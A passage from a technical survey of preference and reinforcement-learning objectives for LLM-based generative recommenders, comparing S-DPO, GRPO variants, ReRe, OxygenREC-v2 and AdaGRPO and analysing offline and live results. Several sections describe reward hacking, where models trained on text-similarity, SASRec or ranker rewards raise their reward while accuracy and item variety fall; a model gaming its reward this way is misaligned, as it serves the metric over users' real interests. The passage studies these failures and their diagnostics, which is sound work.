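Normalisation can also nearly erase useful differences within a group. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spend Search Where It Pays* that beam search often returns near-duplicates with the same opening codes and similar rewards. Suppose two such items have rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, and two unrelated items have 0 and 1. Normalising over all four leaves a difference of only 0.06 between the near-duplicates' advantages. Their Sibling-GRPO compares each item with others that share its prefix, which gives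 the near-duplicates advantages of −1 and 1. This helps if the 0.02 difference is real, but it also magnifies noise in the reward.

Jiang and colleagues also change the search. They train a small network to predict the eventual reward from a partial ID, then use extra computation on partial IDs with a high predicted reward and an uncertain next code. This can find good items that ordinary beam search would drop because their first code is improbable.

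### What S-DPO's tests found

Chen, Tan and colleagues tested S-DPO with Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a user's history and 21 candidates, the item the user took and 20 random ones, and measured HR@1. Random guessing would score 0.048. On LastFM, S-DPO scored 0.6628, against 0.4508 for LLaRA, the best other recommender in the comparison. But LLaRA also represents items differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the loss.

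Their comparison of three preference losses is more informative. Here "three pairs" means ordinary DPO with three separate negatives for each preferred item:

| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 0.6342 | 0.4947 | 0.6381 |
| DPO, three pairs | 0.6413 | 0.4947 | 0.6628 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.6477 | 0.5263 | 0.6661 |

S-DPO scored highest throughout, but the margins were small. The experiment used only 943 MovieLens user sequences, a tenth of them for testing. The scores are consistent with 47 correct answers out of 95 for DPO and 50 for S-DPO. On Goodreads, with about 600 test users, the difference between S-DPO and three-pair DPO is about two users. The stronger reason to prefer S-DPO to three-pair DPO is that it achieves a similar result with less computation.

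Chen, Tan and colleagues also report that DPO generally beat next-token training alone. They repeated the test with other language models, and these are the HR@1 scores on LastFM:

| Training | Llama 1 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Pythia (2.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 0.5980 | 0.7828 | 0.1611 |
| DPO | 0.6084 | 0.7415 | 0.1896 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.6285 | 0.7679 | 0.1948 |
| S-DPO, eight negatives | 0.6365 | 0.7820 | 0.2200 |

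With Mistral, S-DPO did not consistently outperform next-token training, although the paper concludes that it did. DPO lowered Mistral's HR@1 by 0.041, and S-DPO needed eight negatives to match next-token training. On MovieLens, S-DPO with eight negatives beat next-token training for all three models. On LastFM, switching from Llama 1 to Mistral raised HR@1 by 0.185 with next-token training alone, nearly five times the largest gain from preference training with Llama 1. An engineer with a weak base model should probably replace it before changing the loss.

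### ReRe against decoding and preference training

Tan and colleagues set a harder task. Their models had to find the next item in the whole catalogue, which held between 3,685 and 11,251 items. All the systems based on a language model used one with half a billion parameters. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

| System | Toys | Industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0374 | 0.0806 | 0.0167 |
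| BigRec (next-token only) | 0.0468 | 0.0997 | 0.0210 |
| D3 | 0.0612 | 0.1082 | 0.0249 |
| S-DPO | 0.0578 | 0.1082 | 0.0233 |
| SPRec | 0.0602 | 0.1139 | 0.0247 |
| ReRe, without next-token training first | 0.0762 | 0.1256 | 0.0210 |
| ReRe, after next-token training | 0.0679 | 0.1113 | 0.0265 |

D3 changes only the decoding, by removing length normalisation and adding SASRec's scores. It still matches S-DPO on industrial products and beats it on the other two datasets. It roughly matches SPRec, the self-play method, on Yelp and slightly beats it on toys. Much of preference training's apparent gain over BigRec was therefore available without further training of the language model.

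The table also overstates the benefit of S-DPO's training. BigRec kept length normalisation, while Tan and colleagues removed it for D3, S-DPO, SPRec and ReRe, so the gap between BigRec and S-DPO reflects both a new loss and a better decoder. The table has no row for BigRec without length normalisation, which would have separated the two effects.

ReRe has the best score on every dataset, but the best starting point varies. On toys and industrial products, it did better when it started from the original language model. When it started after next-token training, it fell below SPRec on industrial products. On Yelp, starting from the original model gave 0.0210, no better than BigRec. Tan and colleagues suggest that the language model had seen little about local businesses in its original training. If so, it would rarely have generated the right business, and most groups would have had no exact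 match to learn from.

ReRe's lead over D3 on toys is too large to come from the choice of test users. Its HR@10 of 0.1125 is 0.0185 above D3's, while the standard error is about 0.0025, given about 14,000 test cases and an HR@10 near 0.1. On Yelp, there was no real difference between ReRe's best HR@10 (0.0499) and D3's (0.0492).

ReRe also beat D3 on industrial products with three larger language models. With the largest, at seven billion parameters, ReRe's HR@5 was 0.1428 against D3's 0.1171. The NDCG@10 of 0.1432 in the same row must be a mistake. HR@10 was 0.1679, so only 2.51% of hidden items ranked between sixth and tenth. Each of those items scores at most 1/log₂(7), or 0.356, so together they could raise the average from the NDCG@5 of 0.1176 to an NDCG@10 of at most about 0.1265.

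### Why the gaps may be misleading

ReRe had several advantages over S-DPO besides on-policy training. It trained for two epochs instead of one, and each of its groups could contain 15 or 16 wrong items, while S-DPO used three random negatives. Tan and colleagues also set S-DPO's beta to 0.1, although low values had reduced its hit rate in the original tests. A fairer test would have tuned beta and given S-DPO as many negatives as ReRe. Training times on the toy data were similar, at about four hours for ReRe and 3.5 for S-DPO.

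The conventional baseline was probably weak as well. Tan and colleagues trained SASRec with a binary loss, and Xu and colleagues had shown on Amazon beauty products that a full softmax raises its NDCG@10 by 69%. The same proportional gain on toys would lift SASRec from 0.0374 to about 0.063, above D3, S-DPO and SPRec. The gain may not carry over to another dataset, but it is large enough to make the 0.0374 poor evidence that language models beat small recommenders.

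Another problem is that, for every method in the table, the test counts only the logged choice as right. ReRe's exact-match reward does the same, so ReRe trains on almost exactly what the test measures. Using the items the model ranks highest as negatives also raises the risk of false negatives, as with DynamicPO, and the offline score does not measure that harm.

### Comparisons from a shared starting point

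Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of next-token training and GRPO. For each dataset and model size, every reinforcement learning method started from the same next-token model, trained for 600 updates and used the same constrained decoding. The table gives NDCG@5:

| Training | Industrial, 1.5B | Industrial, 3B | Office, 1.5B | Office, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 0.0808 | 0.0845 | 0.0931 | 0.0931 |
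| GRPO, as in MiniOneRec | 0.1084 | 0.1093 | 0.1172 | 0.1172 |
| GRPO with the right item added | 0.1098 | 0.1102 | 0.1189 | 0.1231 |
| Sibling-GRPO | 0.1128 | 0.1119 | 0.1260 | 0.1267 |
| DASO | 0.1183 | 0.1112 | 0.1344 | 0.1331 |

GRPO improved on next-token training by 26% to 34%, while doubling the size of the model made little difference. The next-token stage ran until its validation score stopped improving, so training it for longer would probably not have closed the gap. The differences between the GRPO variants are less certain because each score comes from a single run. The table also leaves out DPO and S-DPO, so it doesn't show whether on-policy training beats a well-tuned preference loss.

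The gain was smaller on a much larger internal dataset at Meta, where the targets covered 225,855 different IDs. GRPO raised the share of correct items in the top 20 from 3.76% to 4.23%, and DASO raised it to 4.67%. For the top item alone, the figures were 0.98% for next-token training, 1.02% for GRPO and 1.23% for DASO. With about 36,000 test prompts, the 0.04-percentage-point difference between next-token training and GRPO is within sampling error.

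Another useful control is a token for the behaviour the model should aim for, such as a click or an order. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one in *OxygenREC-v2*, with logs from JD.com, a Chinese online shop. During training, the token matches what the user did with the target item, so the model can learn that the same user tends to click on one kind of product and buy another. The loss also gives orders more weight than clicks.

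The last stage of training keeps the next-token loss and adds a reward for matching codes. The model generates several lists, and training reinforces only the one that matches the log best. A second copy of the model also sees what the user did later and provides a target for each code. These are the results with parts of that stage removed:

| Training | HR@1 | HR@512 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model, before its final stage | 4.62% | 43.24% |
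| Previous model, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | 5.54% | 43.09% |
| New model, next-token loss only | 5.52% | 43.65% |
| New model, with the matching reward | 5.64% | 43.65% |
| New model, full method | 5.64% | 44.14% |

The full method gained 1.02 percentage points in HR@1 over the previous model, but the new model gained 0.90 points with the next-token loss alone. With that loss alone, it also nearly matched the HR@1 of the system with a reward model and had a higher HR@512, although the two differ in more than their loss because only the new model had the behaviour token. Still, anyone comparing only the first and last rows would credit the new final stage with more than eight times its actual contribution to HR@1.

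### Results from live systems

JD.com also tested OxygenREC-v2 on six parts of its shop. Each test ran for five to eight days on 5% to 20% of the traffic there and compared the new model with the one then in use. The first five tests covered the behaviour token and a change that lets the model generate several items in one sequence. Only the last covered the reinforcement learning stage. An asterisk marks a result with p below 0.05:

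| Part of the shop | Click rate | Conversion rate | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage section | +0.09% | +3.62%* | +21.21%* |
| Discount feed | +0.08% | +1.61%* | +2.80% |
| Free-shipping feed | +1.39%* | +4.44%* | +6.86% |
| Flash-sale feed | +0.01% | +2.90%* | +1.09% |
| After adding to the basket | −0.34% | +2.15%* | −2.34% |
| Product page (reinforcement learning) | −0.03% | +0.56% | +4.25%* |

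The evidence is stronger for the behaviour token and list generation, because conversion rose significantly in all five tests. Sales are a noisier measure because a few expensive orders can change the total, so the 21% rise on the homepage may not last. The reinforcement learning stage did not significantly change clicks or conversion. Sales rose with a p-value of 0.048, which is weak evidence when three measures are tested. That test also introduced a single model for all parts of the shop, so it did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

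Preference training also added only a little in the live test of the first OneRec, as did GR4AD-X's refinement of its value signal. Tang and colleagues describe OneRec-V2, the next version of Kuaishou's system, which trains on real user feedback instead of a learned reward. They think this makes reward hacking less likely, but positive feedback is scarce, and it is hard to work out which recommendation deserves credit when the platform has several goals.

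Pinterest's PinRec is similar to JD.com's behaviour token approach. According to Tang and colleagues, it generates recommendations for a chosen kind of engagement, which requires no preference pairs.

*Shape Your Feed* (2026) uses DPO in a conversational recommender where a language model scores how well content fits the user. The preference pairs come from explicit feedback or, where there is none, from the judgements of several language models. The engineers repeat DPO regularly so the scorer learns from new feedback. Together, next-token training and DPO raised the scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 53.0% for a prompted model to 79.5%. They also halved the response time to 323 milliseconds. The F1 score measures agreement with labels, so it does not show whether users preferred the resulting feed.

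### Choosing an objective

The choice depends mainly on what the log contains and how much computation the engineer can spend on generating recommendations during training:

| Available data | Budget | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks or purchases | One training run | Next-token training, with a decoder that sorts by item probability |
| Clicks, basket additions and orders, labelled separately | One training run | Next-token training with the target behaviour as an input |
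| Dislikes, or items the user saw and skipped | A second, shorter run | S-DPO, or Mult-DPO if users have several liked items |
| Clicks or purchases | A second run that generates about 16 items per example | GRPO with an exact-match reward |
| A reward model for whole lists | Repeated generation and live tests | DPO on the best and worst lists, or reinforcement learning |

Next-token training comes first in most cases because it takes little compute and the other methods usually start from it. The engineer should improve the model's decoding before adding another stage, and should also compare the model with a SASRec trained with a full softmax. If SASRec performs better, preference training is unlikely to be the most urgent improvement.

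Preference losses make the most sense when the rejected items carry information that the next-token loss cannot use. With random negatives, the second training run may not be worth the trouble, because next-token training beat plain DPO on all three datasets in both Zhu and colleagues' and Liao and colleagues' comparisons. If the engineer does use DPO, continuing the next-token loss alongside it is a simple safeguard.

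GRPO suits a log with only positive choices, provided that the model can already find some of them. An engineer can check this before a full run by generating a group of 16 items for each of a few thousand training users and counting the groups that contain the right item. If few do, more next-token training or partial guidance like DASO's should come first. If many do but the model ranks the right item too low, GRPO has a reward signal to learn from.

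## When the reward rises and the recommendations get worse

ReRe's exact-match reward teaches the model nothing when a group misses the right item. A dense reward scores every item, so the model could learn something from every group. Tan and colleagues tried two. One is the similarity between the text of the generated item and that of the item the user took. The other is SASRec's score for the generated item. Both did far worse than exact match:

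| Reward | HR@10, industrial | NDCG@10, industrial | NDCG@10, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.0733 |
| Text similarity | 0.0587 | 0.0394 | 0.0307 |
| SASRec score | 0.0889 | 0.0414 | 0.0197 |

Both dense rewards kept rising during training even as NDCG@10 fell, which is reward hacking.

A reward based on text similarity favours compromises between the items users buy. Suppose that, among users with the same history, half buy item A next and half buy item B, and the two items have a similarity of 0.4. A third item, M, has a similarity of 0.8 to both. Recommending A earns a reward of 1 when the user buys A and 0.4 when the user buys B, for an average of 0.7. Recommending M always earns 0.8, so M earns the highest average reward even though nobody buys it.

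When SASRec ranked the industrial products itself, its NDCG@10 was about twice that of the language model trained on its scores, so SASRec's weakness as a recommender cannot fully explain why those scores failed as a reward. They may have failed partly because the average reward is highest when the model always generates the item SASRec scores highest, so the reward does little to shape the rest of the list. The models in the comparison also seem to have skipped next-token training, because the best score reported there is the one ReRe reached without that stage. If so, they had learned little from the log before training on the misleading reward began.

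Exact match avoids the problem offline because it rewards almost exactly what the test measures.

The risk remains even without a reward model. Tan and colleagues also tracked S-DPO's reward margin, which is the preferred item's implicit reward minus the average for the negatives. On industrial products, the margin and NDCG@10 diverged during training. On toys they agreed better, but NDCG@10 changed too little to show whether the two reliably move together.

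### Steady accuracy with fewer items

The damage is harder to notice when accuracy barely changes. Li and colleagues gave a language model with half a billion parameters next-token training, then 400 steps of GRPO with SASRec's scores as the reward. They used Amazon beauty products (7,819 items and 15,750 test users) and sports products (10,052 items and 19,679 test users). As well as accuracy, they counted how many different items came first in at least one user's list. The results after GRPO are averages of three runs:

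| Dataset and ID type | HR@10 before | HR@10 after | First-ranked items before | First-ranked items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, semantic | 0.0851 | 0.0843 | 1,317 | 837 |
| Sports, semantic | 0.0473 | 0.0418 | 840 | 169 |
| Beauty, atomic | 0.0899 | 0.0888 | 857 | 544 |
| Sports, atomic | 0.0487 | 0.0496 | 463 | 168 |

This is exposure collapse, a large fall in the number of different items a recommender shows across its users. Li and colleagues set the threshold at a 30% fall in the number of different items ranked first, and all four settings exceeded it. HR@10 changed significantly only on sports products with semantic IDs, so an engineer watching HR@10 would have seen nothing wrong in the other three settings. With a larger language model on beauty products, HR@10 rose from 0.0744 to 0.0777 while the number of different items ranked first fell from 841 to 648.

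The averages also don't show which users got worse recommendations. Among users whose hidden item was moderately popular, HR@10 with semantic IDs fell from 0.0346 to 0.0315 on beauty products and from 0.0123 to 0.0054 on sports products.

This narrowness did not come from SASRec, which puts 3,407 different items first on beauty products and 1,356 on sports products when it ranks the catalogue directly. But SASRec was less accurate than the language model it was used to train. On beauty products, its HR@10 was 0.0695, against 0.0851 for the language model before GRPO, so closer agreement with SASRec was not clearly an improvement.

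### Splitting the score in two

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split SASRec's score for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i).

The item mean, m(i), is the item's average score over many users' histories. The user-specific remainder, e(u, i), is this user's score minus that average. Suppose a popular shampoo scores 5.0 for a user and averages 4.8, while a beard oil scores 4.0 for the same user and averages 0.5. The raw score favours the shampoo by 1.0, but the remainder is 0.2 for the shampoo and 3.5 for the beard oil, so it favours the oil by 3.3.

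They then trained separate models on the item mean and the user-specific part. With semantic IDs, the model trained on the item mean alone ranked only 32 different items first on beauty products and 15 on sports products, and its HR@10 on beauty products fell to 0.0318. The model trained on the user-specific part alone ranked 1,830 and 699 different items first. Increasing the weight of the item mean steadily reduced the number of different first-ranked items. On beauty products, there were 1,349 at half the original weight, 837 at the original weight and 358 at double the original weight.

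One control tested whether GRPO itself caused the collapse, whatever the reward, by giving each generated item a random number as its reward. The count stayed within 21 items of its starting value in every setting, which rules out a side effect of the procedure. But random rewards push in no consistent direction, so the collapse could still be a side effect of any reward that does. A second control addressed this by using exact match with a rank penalty as the reward. This raised the count on beauty products, to 1,659 with semantic IDs, and lowered it by no more than 13% on sports products.

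The experiments show that the item mean contributes to the collapse, but not how much. A likely reason for its strong effect is that the language model uses the same weights for every user. An item with a high mean pushes those weights in the same direction for nearly everyone, while the user-specific parts push in different directions and partly cancel.

Popularity only partly explains the item mean. The logarithm of an item's interaction count explains 38% of the variation in item means on beauty products and 67% on sports products. The pattern also isn't specific to SASRec, since the number of first-ranked items fell with each of the three other conventional recommenders that Li and colleagues used as the source of the reward.

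### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correction, centring, subtracts each item's mean from its reward, so the model trains only on the user-specific part. To estimate the means, Li and colleagues scored the whole catalogue for 4,000 training histories before GRPO began. On beauty products, 500 histories gave almost the same result.

Centring leaves some items with more variable scores than others, and these can still earn the highest rewards for many users. A second correction, standardisation, therefore also divides by the item's standard deviation s(i):

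(r(u, i) − m(i)) / max(s(i), s₀).

The floor s₀ prevents a tiny standard deviation from inflating the reward. These are the results with semantic IDs, alongside other remedies:

| Training | Beauty: HR@10 | Beauty: first-ranked items | Sports: HR@10 | Sports: first-ranked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| SASRec score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| With ten times the KL penalty | 0.0843 | 847 | 0.0426 | 192 |
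| With a popularity penalty | 0.0852 | 1,377 | 0.0447 | 349 |
| With half the item mean removed | 0.0850 | 1,349 | 0.0456 | 364 |
| With centring | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
| With standardisation | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |
| Exact match with rank penalty | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 0.0495 | 788 |

Compared with the uncorrected reward, centring lowered HR@10 on beauty products by about 0.003, a small but statistically significant loss, and raised it in the other three settings. The loss on beauty products was uneven across users. With standardisation, HR@10 rose from 0.0315 to 0.0401 for users whose hidden item was moderately popular and fell from 0.1556 to 0.1416 for those whose hidden item was popular. Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on the platform's goals.

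Removing only half the item mean may be a better first choice where the loss of accuracy matters. On beauty products it restored the original variety with no measurable loss of accuracy, though on sports products it recovered much less variety than standardisation did. The correction should also start with the first training step, because phasing it in over the whole run left 1,223 different items ranked first on beauty products, compared with 1,349 under a constant half-strength correction.

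A stronger KL penalty is a common remedy for a model that drifts too far from its reference, but here a tenfold increase changed the count by at most 23 items in any setting. Even the larger penalty was weak. In one slow run with atomic IDs, the KL divergence reached 0.47, which gives a penalty of about 0.0005 with the original coefficient and 0.005 with the larger one, whereas GRPO scales the advantages in each group to a standard deviation of 1. A much stronger penalty might preserve variety, but it would also hold back useful changes, because it penalises any move away from the reference, whether or not the move is an improvement.

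Exact match had the highest HR@10 on both datasets in the table, but it used a higher learning rate, so the comparison isn't quite fair. With atomic IDs, where the learning rates were equal, exact match beat standardisation on beauty products (0.0925 to 0.0903) but lost on sports products (0.0501 to 0.0513). An engineer with an ordinary log of clicks or purchases should therefore try exact match before building and correcting a SASRec reward.

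### How DPO overshoots

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss can still fall while the ranking gets worse. One cause is that the model moves too far from the reference model, since a single logged preference for A over B doesn't limit how far apart their probabilities can move. Raising the model's probability of that preference from 50% to 90% requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow ninefold if beta is 1. If beta is 0.1, the value in Tan and colleagues' S-DPO runs, the ratio must grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A change that large will probably alter the probabilities of other items too.

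In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that as language models trained with DPO moved further from their reference models, their outputs first improved and then got worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had described the same pattern in models optimised against a separate reward model. DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the loss depends only on the probabilities of items in the training pairs, so probability can move to any other item without raising the loss.

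The poor results that Chen, Tan and colleagues had with low values of beta fit this account.

The other cause is that the preferred item can become less probable. The loss falls when A's probability rises relative to B's, even if both probabilities drop. In the earlier example, the reference model gave A a probability of 0.10 and B 0.40. Suppose training lowers A to 0.05 and B to 0.02. With beta at 1, their implicit rewards are −0.69 and −3.00, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.095. A, the item the user took, is now half as likely as before, and 0.43 of probability has moved to items outside the pair.

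Razin and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. If every item had an independent score, a small training step on one pair would always make the preferred item more probable. But items in a language model share weights, so a change meant for one item affects others.

Take a simple model that scores films on how much comedy and how much horror they contain. A horror comedy has 1 unit of comedy and 0.5 of horror, a plain comedy has 1 and 0, and a horror film has 0 and 1. The user took the horror comedy, and the plain comedy is the rejected item. Both contain the same amount of comedy, so training can separate them only by giving horror more weight. If that weight rises by 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

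| Film | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror comedy (preferred) | +0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Plain comedy (rejected) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Horror film (not in the pair) | +0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.576, yet most of the benefit goes to a film the user did not choose.

Razin and colleagues link the effect to pairs whose two outputs have similar internal representations. In a recommender, two editions of the same game would be a risky pair. Semantic IDs add a related problem when both items begin with the same codes. The probability of those codes cancels out of the loss, so the loss on that pair doesn't penalise a fall in that probability.

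The evidence from recommenders is indirect. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, adding a next-token loss on the preferred item improved DPO. This would be expected if displacement were part of the problem, because the added loss directly raises the preferred item's probability, but it could also help for other reasons. Displacement is also not involved in every case where loss and accuracy both fall. Hu and colleagues blamed easy negatives for DMPO's decline.

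An engineer can check for displacement by recording the preferred item's probability during training. If the model generates titles, the engineer should calculate this probability over real catalogue items only, because some of the lost probability may have gone to invented titles, which constrained decoding removes anyway.

### Rankers that misjudge unfamiliar items

Large platforms usually have a ranking model, and many use it as the reward for a generative recommender. Tang and colleagues argue that such a ranker is unreliable when it scores outputs unlike its training data. The generator can then raise its reward by producing outputs that the ranker mistakenly scores highly. JD.com's previous system combined the ranker's score with rewards for valid format, relative order and diversity, and tuning the balance between them became a separate problem.

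Tang and colleagues' comparison only partly supports their diagnosis of reward hacking. Training with the ranker as the reward raised HR@1 but slightly lowered HR@512. Recall@512, the share of a user's chosen items that appear among the 512 candidates, rose from 34.95% to 36.24%, so the model found more relevant items. This contradicts their conclusion that the ranker reorders candidates without adding relevant ones. Five of the seven measures improved. The ranker may well have made serious mistakes, but these results are weak evidence of reward hacking.

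OxygenREC-v2 rewards the generator for matching the logged codes, so there is no ranker to exploit, and an unfamiliar output can earn a high reward only if it matches what the user did. The training signal from the copy of the model that is given the user's later behaviour also needed limits. Using that signal for every code gave an HR@1 of 5.42%, slightly below next-token training alone. The full method therefore uses one loss for the 20% of codes where that copy is most certain and a different loss for the 20% where it is least certain.

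### Using the ranker only where it helps

A different group at JD.com kept the ranker but restricted its use. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the ranker had information the generator lacked. The generator produced 50 candidates for each user, and they compared where the two models ranked the item the user took. Its average position was 15.8 for the generator and 15.3 for the ranker. With 128 candidates, the ranker did slightly worse than the generator.

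The average conceals large differences between cases. In the 42% of cases where the generator placed the item outside its top third, the ranker improved the average position from 30.1 to 18.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that the ranker is useful on these hard cases.

Part of that improvement arises because they selected cases in which the generator had done badly, so almost any other ordering would do better. A random ordering would place the item about 25th on average, which accounts for about 5 of the 11 places gained. The same figures imply that in the remaining 58% of cases the ranker moved the item down from about 5th to 13th. Two equally good models that make different mistakes would produce much the same pattern. Still, the ranker's 18.7 is clearly better than chance, so it has some information that the generator lacks.

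Their method, AdaGRPO, always trains with the next-token loss and adds the GRPO loss only when an example passes two tests:

1. The case is hard for the generator, which scores the item the user took below its own top 16 of 50 candidates.
2. The ranker seems reliable for this user. It must place that item in its top 16 and place five items generated for other users below 45th.

In the preliminary analysis with 50 candidates, only 11.6% of cases passed both tests. The next table shows accuracy at the end of training, along with the share of outputs that matched no real item:

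| Training | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO with the ranker's score | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO plus next-token loss, fixed mix | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, first test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

Training with GRPO alone led to reward hacking. The ranker's average click score for the top ten items rose from 0.198 to 0.216, while HR@10 fell and invalid outputs increased elevenfold. The fixed mix reached a higher click score, 0.239, without losing accuracy at the top ten. A high reward alone is therefore not evidence of hacking, so an engineer has to compare it with an independent measure.

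AdaGRPO reduced the problem but may not have removed it. Its HR@10 peaked at 12.18% partway through training and then fell to 11.63%, so choosing when to stop training still matters. Xu and colleagues limited training to one week of logs, about 175,000 sequences. When they used more data with standard GRPO, HR@10 dropped sharply, and they had not found a reliable fix.

The comparison lacks an important control, a run trained with the next-token loss alone. AdaGRPO applies only that loss to most examples, so some or all of its gain may come from further next-token training on recent data. The breakdown by difficulty also does not match the main result. Across five groups of equal size, HR@10 averages 10.66% for the fixed mix and 10.71% for AdaGRPO, a gap of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.57 in the table.

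The live results are more encouraging. In an eight-day test, AdaGRPO raised product page views by 0.43%, click rate by 0.27% and dwell time by 0.23% compared with the production system, all statistically significant. Users also saw items from 0.25% more product categories, so exposure showed no sign of collapse at the category level. An earlier test of the fixed mix found no significant change in views, clicks or dwell time. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they do not show how much using the ranker selectively contributed.

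### Symptoms, checks and repairs

| Symptom | Check | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but held-out accuracy falls | Plot both at every checkpoint, next to an exact-match run | Stop at the best validation checkpoint, then switch to exact match or add the next-token loss |
| Accuracy holds steady but users see fewer different items | Count first-ranked items, and measure HR separately for popular and less popular items | Remove half of each item's mean score from the reward, then try standardisation |
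| DPO's margin grows but the ranking does not improve | Measure the rank of held-out items by the model's own probabilities | Stop earlier or raise beta |
| The preferred item becomes less probable during DPO | Record its probability among real catalogue items | Add the next-token loss and drop pairs of near-identical items |
| A ranker gives high scores to unfamiliar items | See where it places the item the user took, and items generated for other users | Use its score only for examples that pass both tests |
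| The model generates more invalid identifiers | Count them with constrained decoding switched off | Add or strengthen the next-token loss |

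## When the signal is not what the platform values

A recommender can learn the patterns in its log accurately and, as a result, recommend items the platform values less. Suppose a platform shows type A items 1,000 times and gets 80 clicks, each worth 1.0 on some scale of lasting satisfaction. It shows type B items 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks, each worth only 0.5, perhaps because type B items have tempting thumbnails but disappoint many of the people who open them.

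| Per 1,000 impressions | Clicks | Value per click | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80 | 1.0 | 80 |
| Type B | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Type B, after producers copy it | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

Training on clicks favours B, so 1,000 impressions yield 50 units of value instead of 80. Users do click B more often, so the model has learned its signal correctly, unlike a model that exploits errors in a reward model. A better loss or a longer log would only increase the model's confidence that users click B more often.

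Producers then notice that the platform favours B and make low-quality copies, which lowers the value of a click to 0.3. Users still click 100 times, so the click rate stays the same. Offline accuracy also stays the same, because the hidden item in the test is itself a logged click. Total value has fallen from 50 to 30, but the log doesn't record the drop. This drop is signal drift, whereas the earlier loss from 80 to 50 happened because the signal was wrong from the start.

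### Counting every click the same

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that such a gap can open even when users always choose what is best for them. In its model, a platform recommends two new items in each round, and the user takes one of them or neither. Popular items have the same base utility for everyone, set here to 1. Niche items have a base utility of (1 − p)/p for their fans, who are a small share p of users, and −1 for everyone else. If fans make up 1% of users, a niche item has a base utility of 99 for each fan, and its average over all users is zero, the same as for taking nothing. Each option's utility also has a random part, and the user takes the option with the highest total.

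Engagement is the sum over all rounds of the probability that the user takes an item, with each round counting δ times as much as the one before. Someone offered two popular items takes one of them 84% of the time, while a non-fan offered one popular and one niche item takes either one 76% of the time. If fans are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement never recommends a niche item, so the platform never learns who the fans are.

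Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that starts with one item of each type and switches to two popular items once the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. These are the differences when fans are very rare:

| Discount factor δ | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that cares about the future (a high δ) gives up almost no engagement, because the test is so quick. A fan would choose the niche item almost every time, so one round in which the user passes it over is enough to identify a non-fan. Non-fans see only about 1.1 mixed pairs on average. Real tastes usually take longer to discover, so testing for them would sacrifice more engagement.

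The size of the utility gain depends heavily on the assumption that fans become more enthusiastic in proportion to how rare they are. Together they therefore always add about 1 to average utility per round, which is about 54% of the 1.86 that the popular-only policy provides. The whole gain goes to the fans, while everyone else loses a little.

The direction of the result is more robust. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform with no information about how tastes vary. It recommended mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type the user had chosen more often. When few users liked niche items and the platform was patient, this simple policy also gained a lot of utility while losing very little engagement.

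### Staying longer than one wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops the assumption that people choose what they want. It compares scrolling through a feed to eating potato chips at a party, where a host who refills an empty bowl may not be giving the guest what they want.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each session. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self remains interested after each item with probability q, and while interested it gains v per item on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected utility, U, are

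T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers those the user sees after having had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| q (lasting interest) | p (impulse to continue) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
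| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Sessions in the last two rows are equally long, but user utility is 0 in one and 10 in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. OneRec's filter for high-quality sessions, which includes a minimum watch time, has the same problem. If p rises any further in the fourth row, utility becomes negative and the user stops visiting, so engagement drops from its peak to zero without warning.

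More absorbing content can help users up to a point. Suppose that q is 0.8 and v = 2 + p. Utility then peaks at 6.5, when sessions last 6.2 items. Sessions keep lengthening to 14.5 items, while utility falls to zero. A platform that optimised session length would at first help its users and later harm them, even as its metric kept rising.

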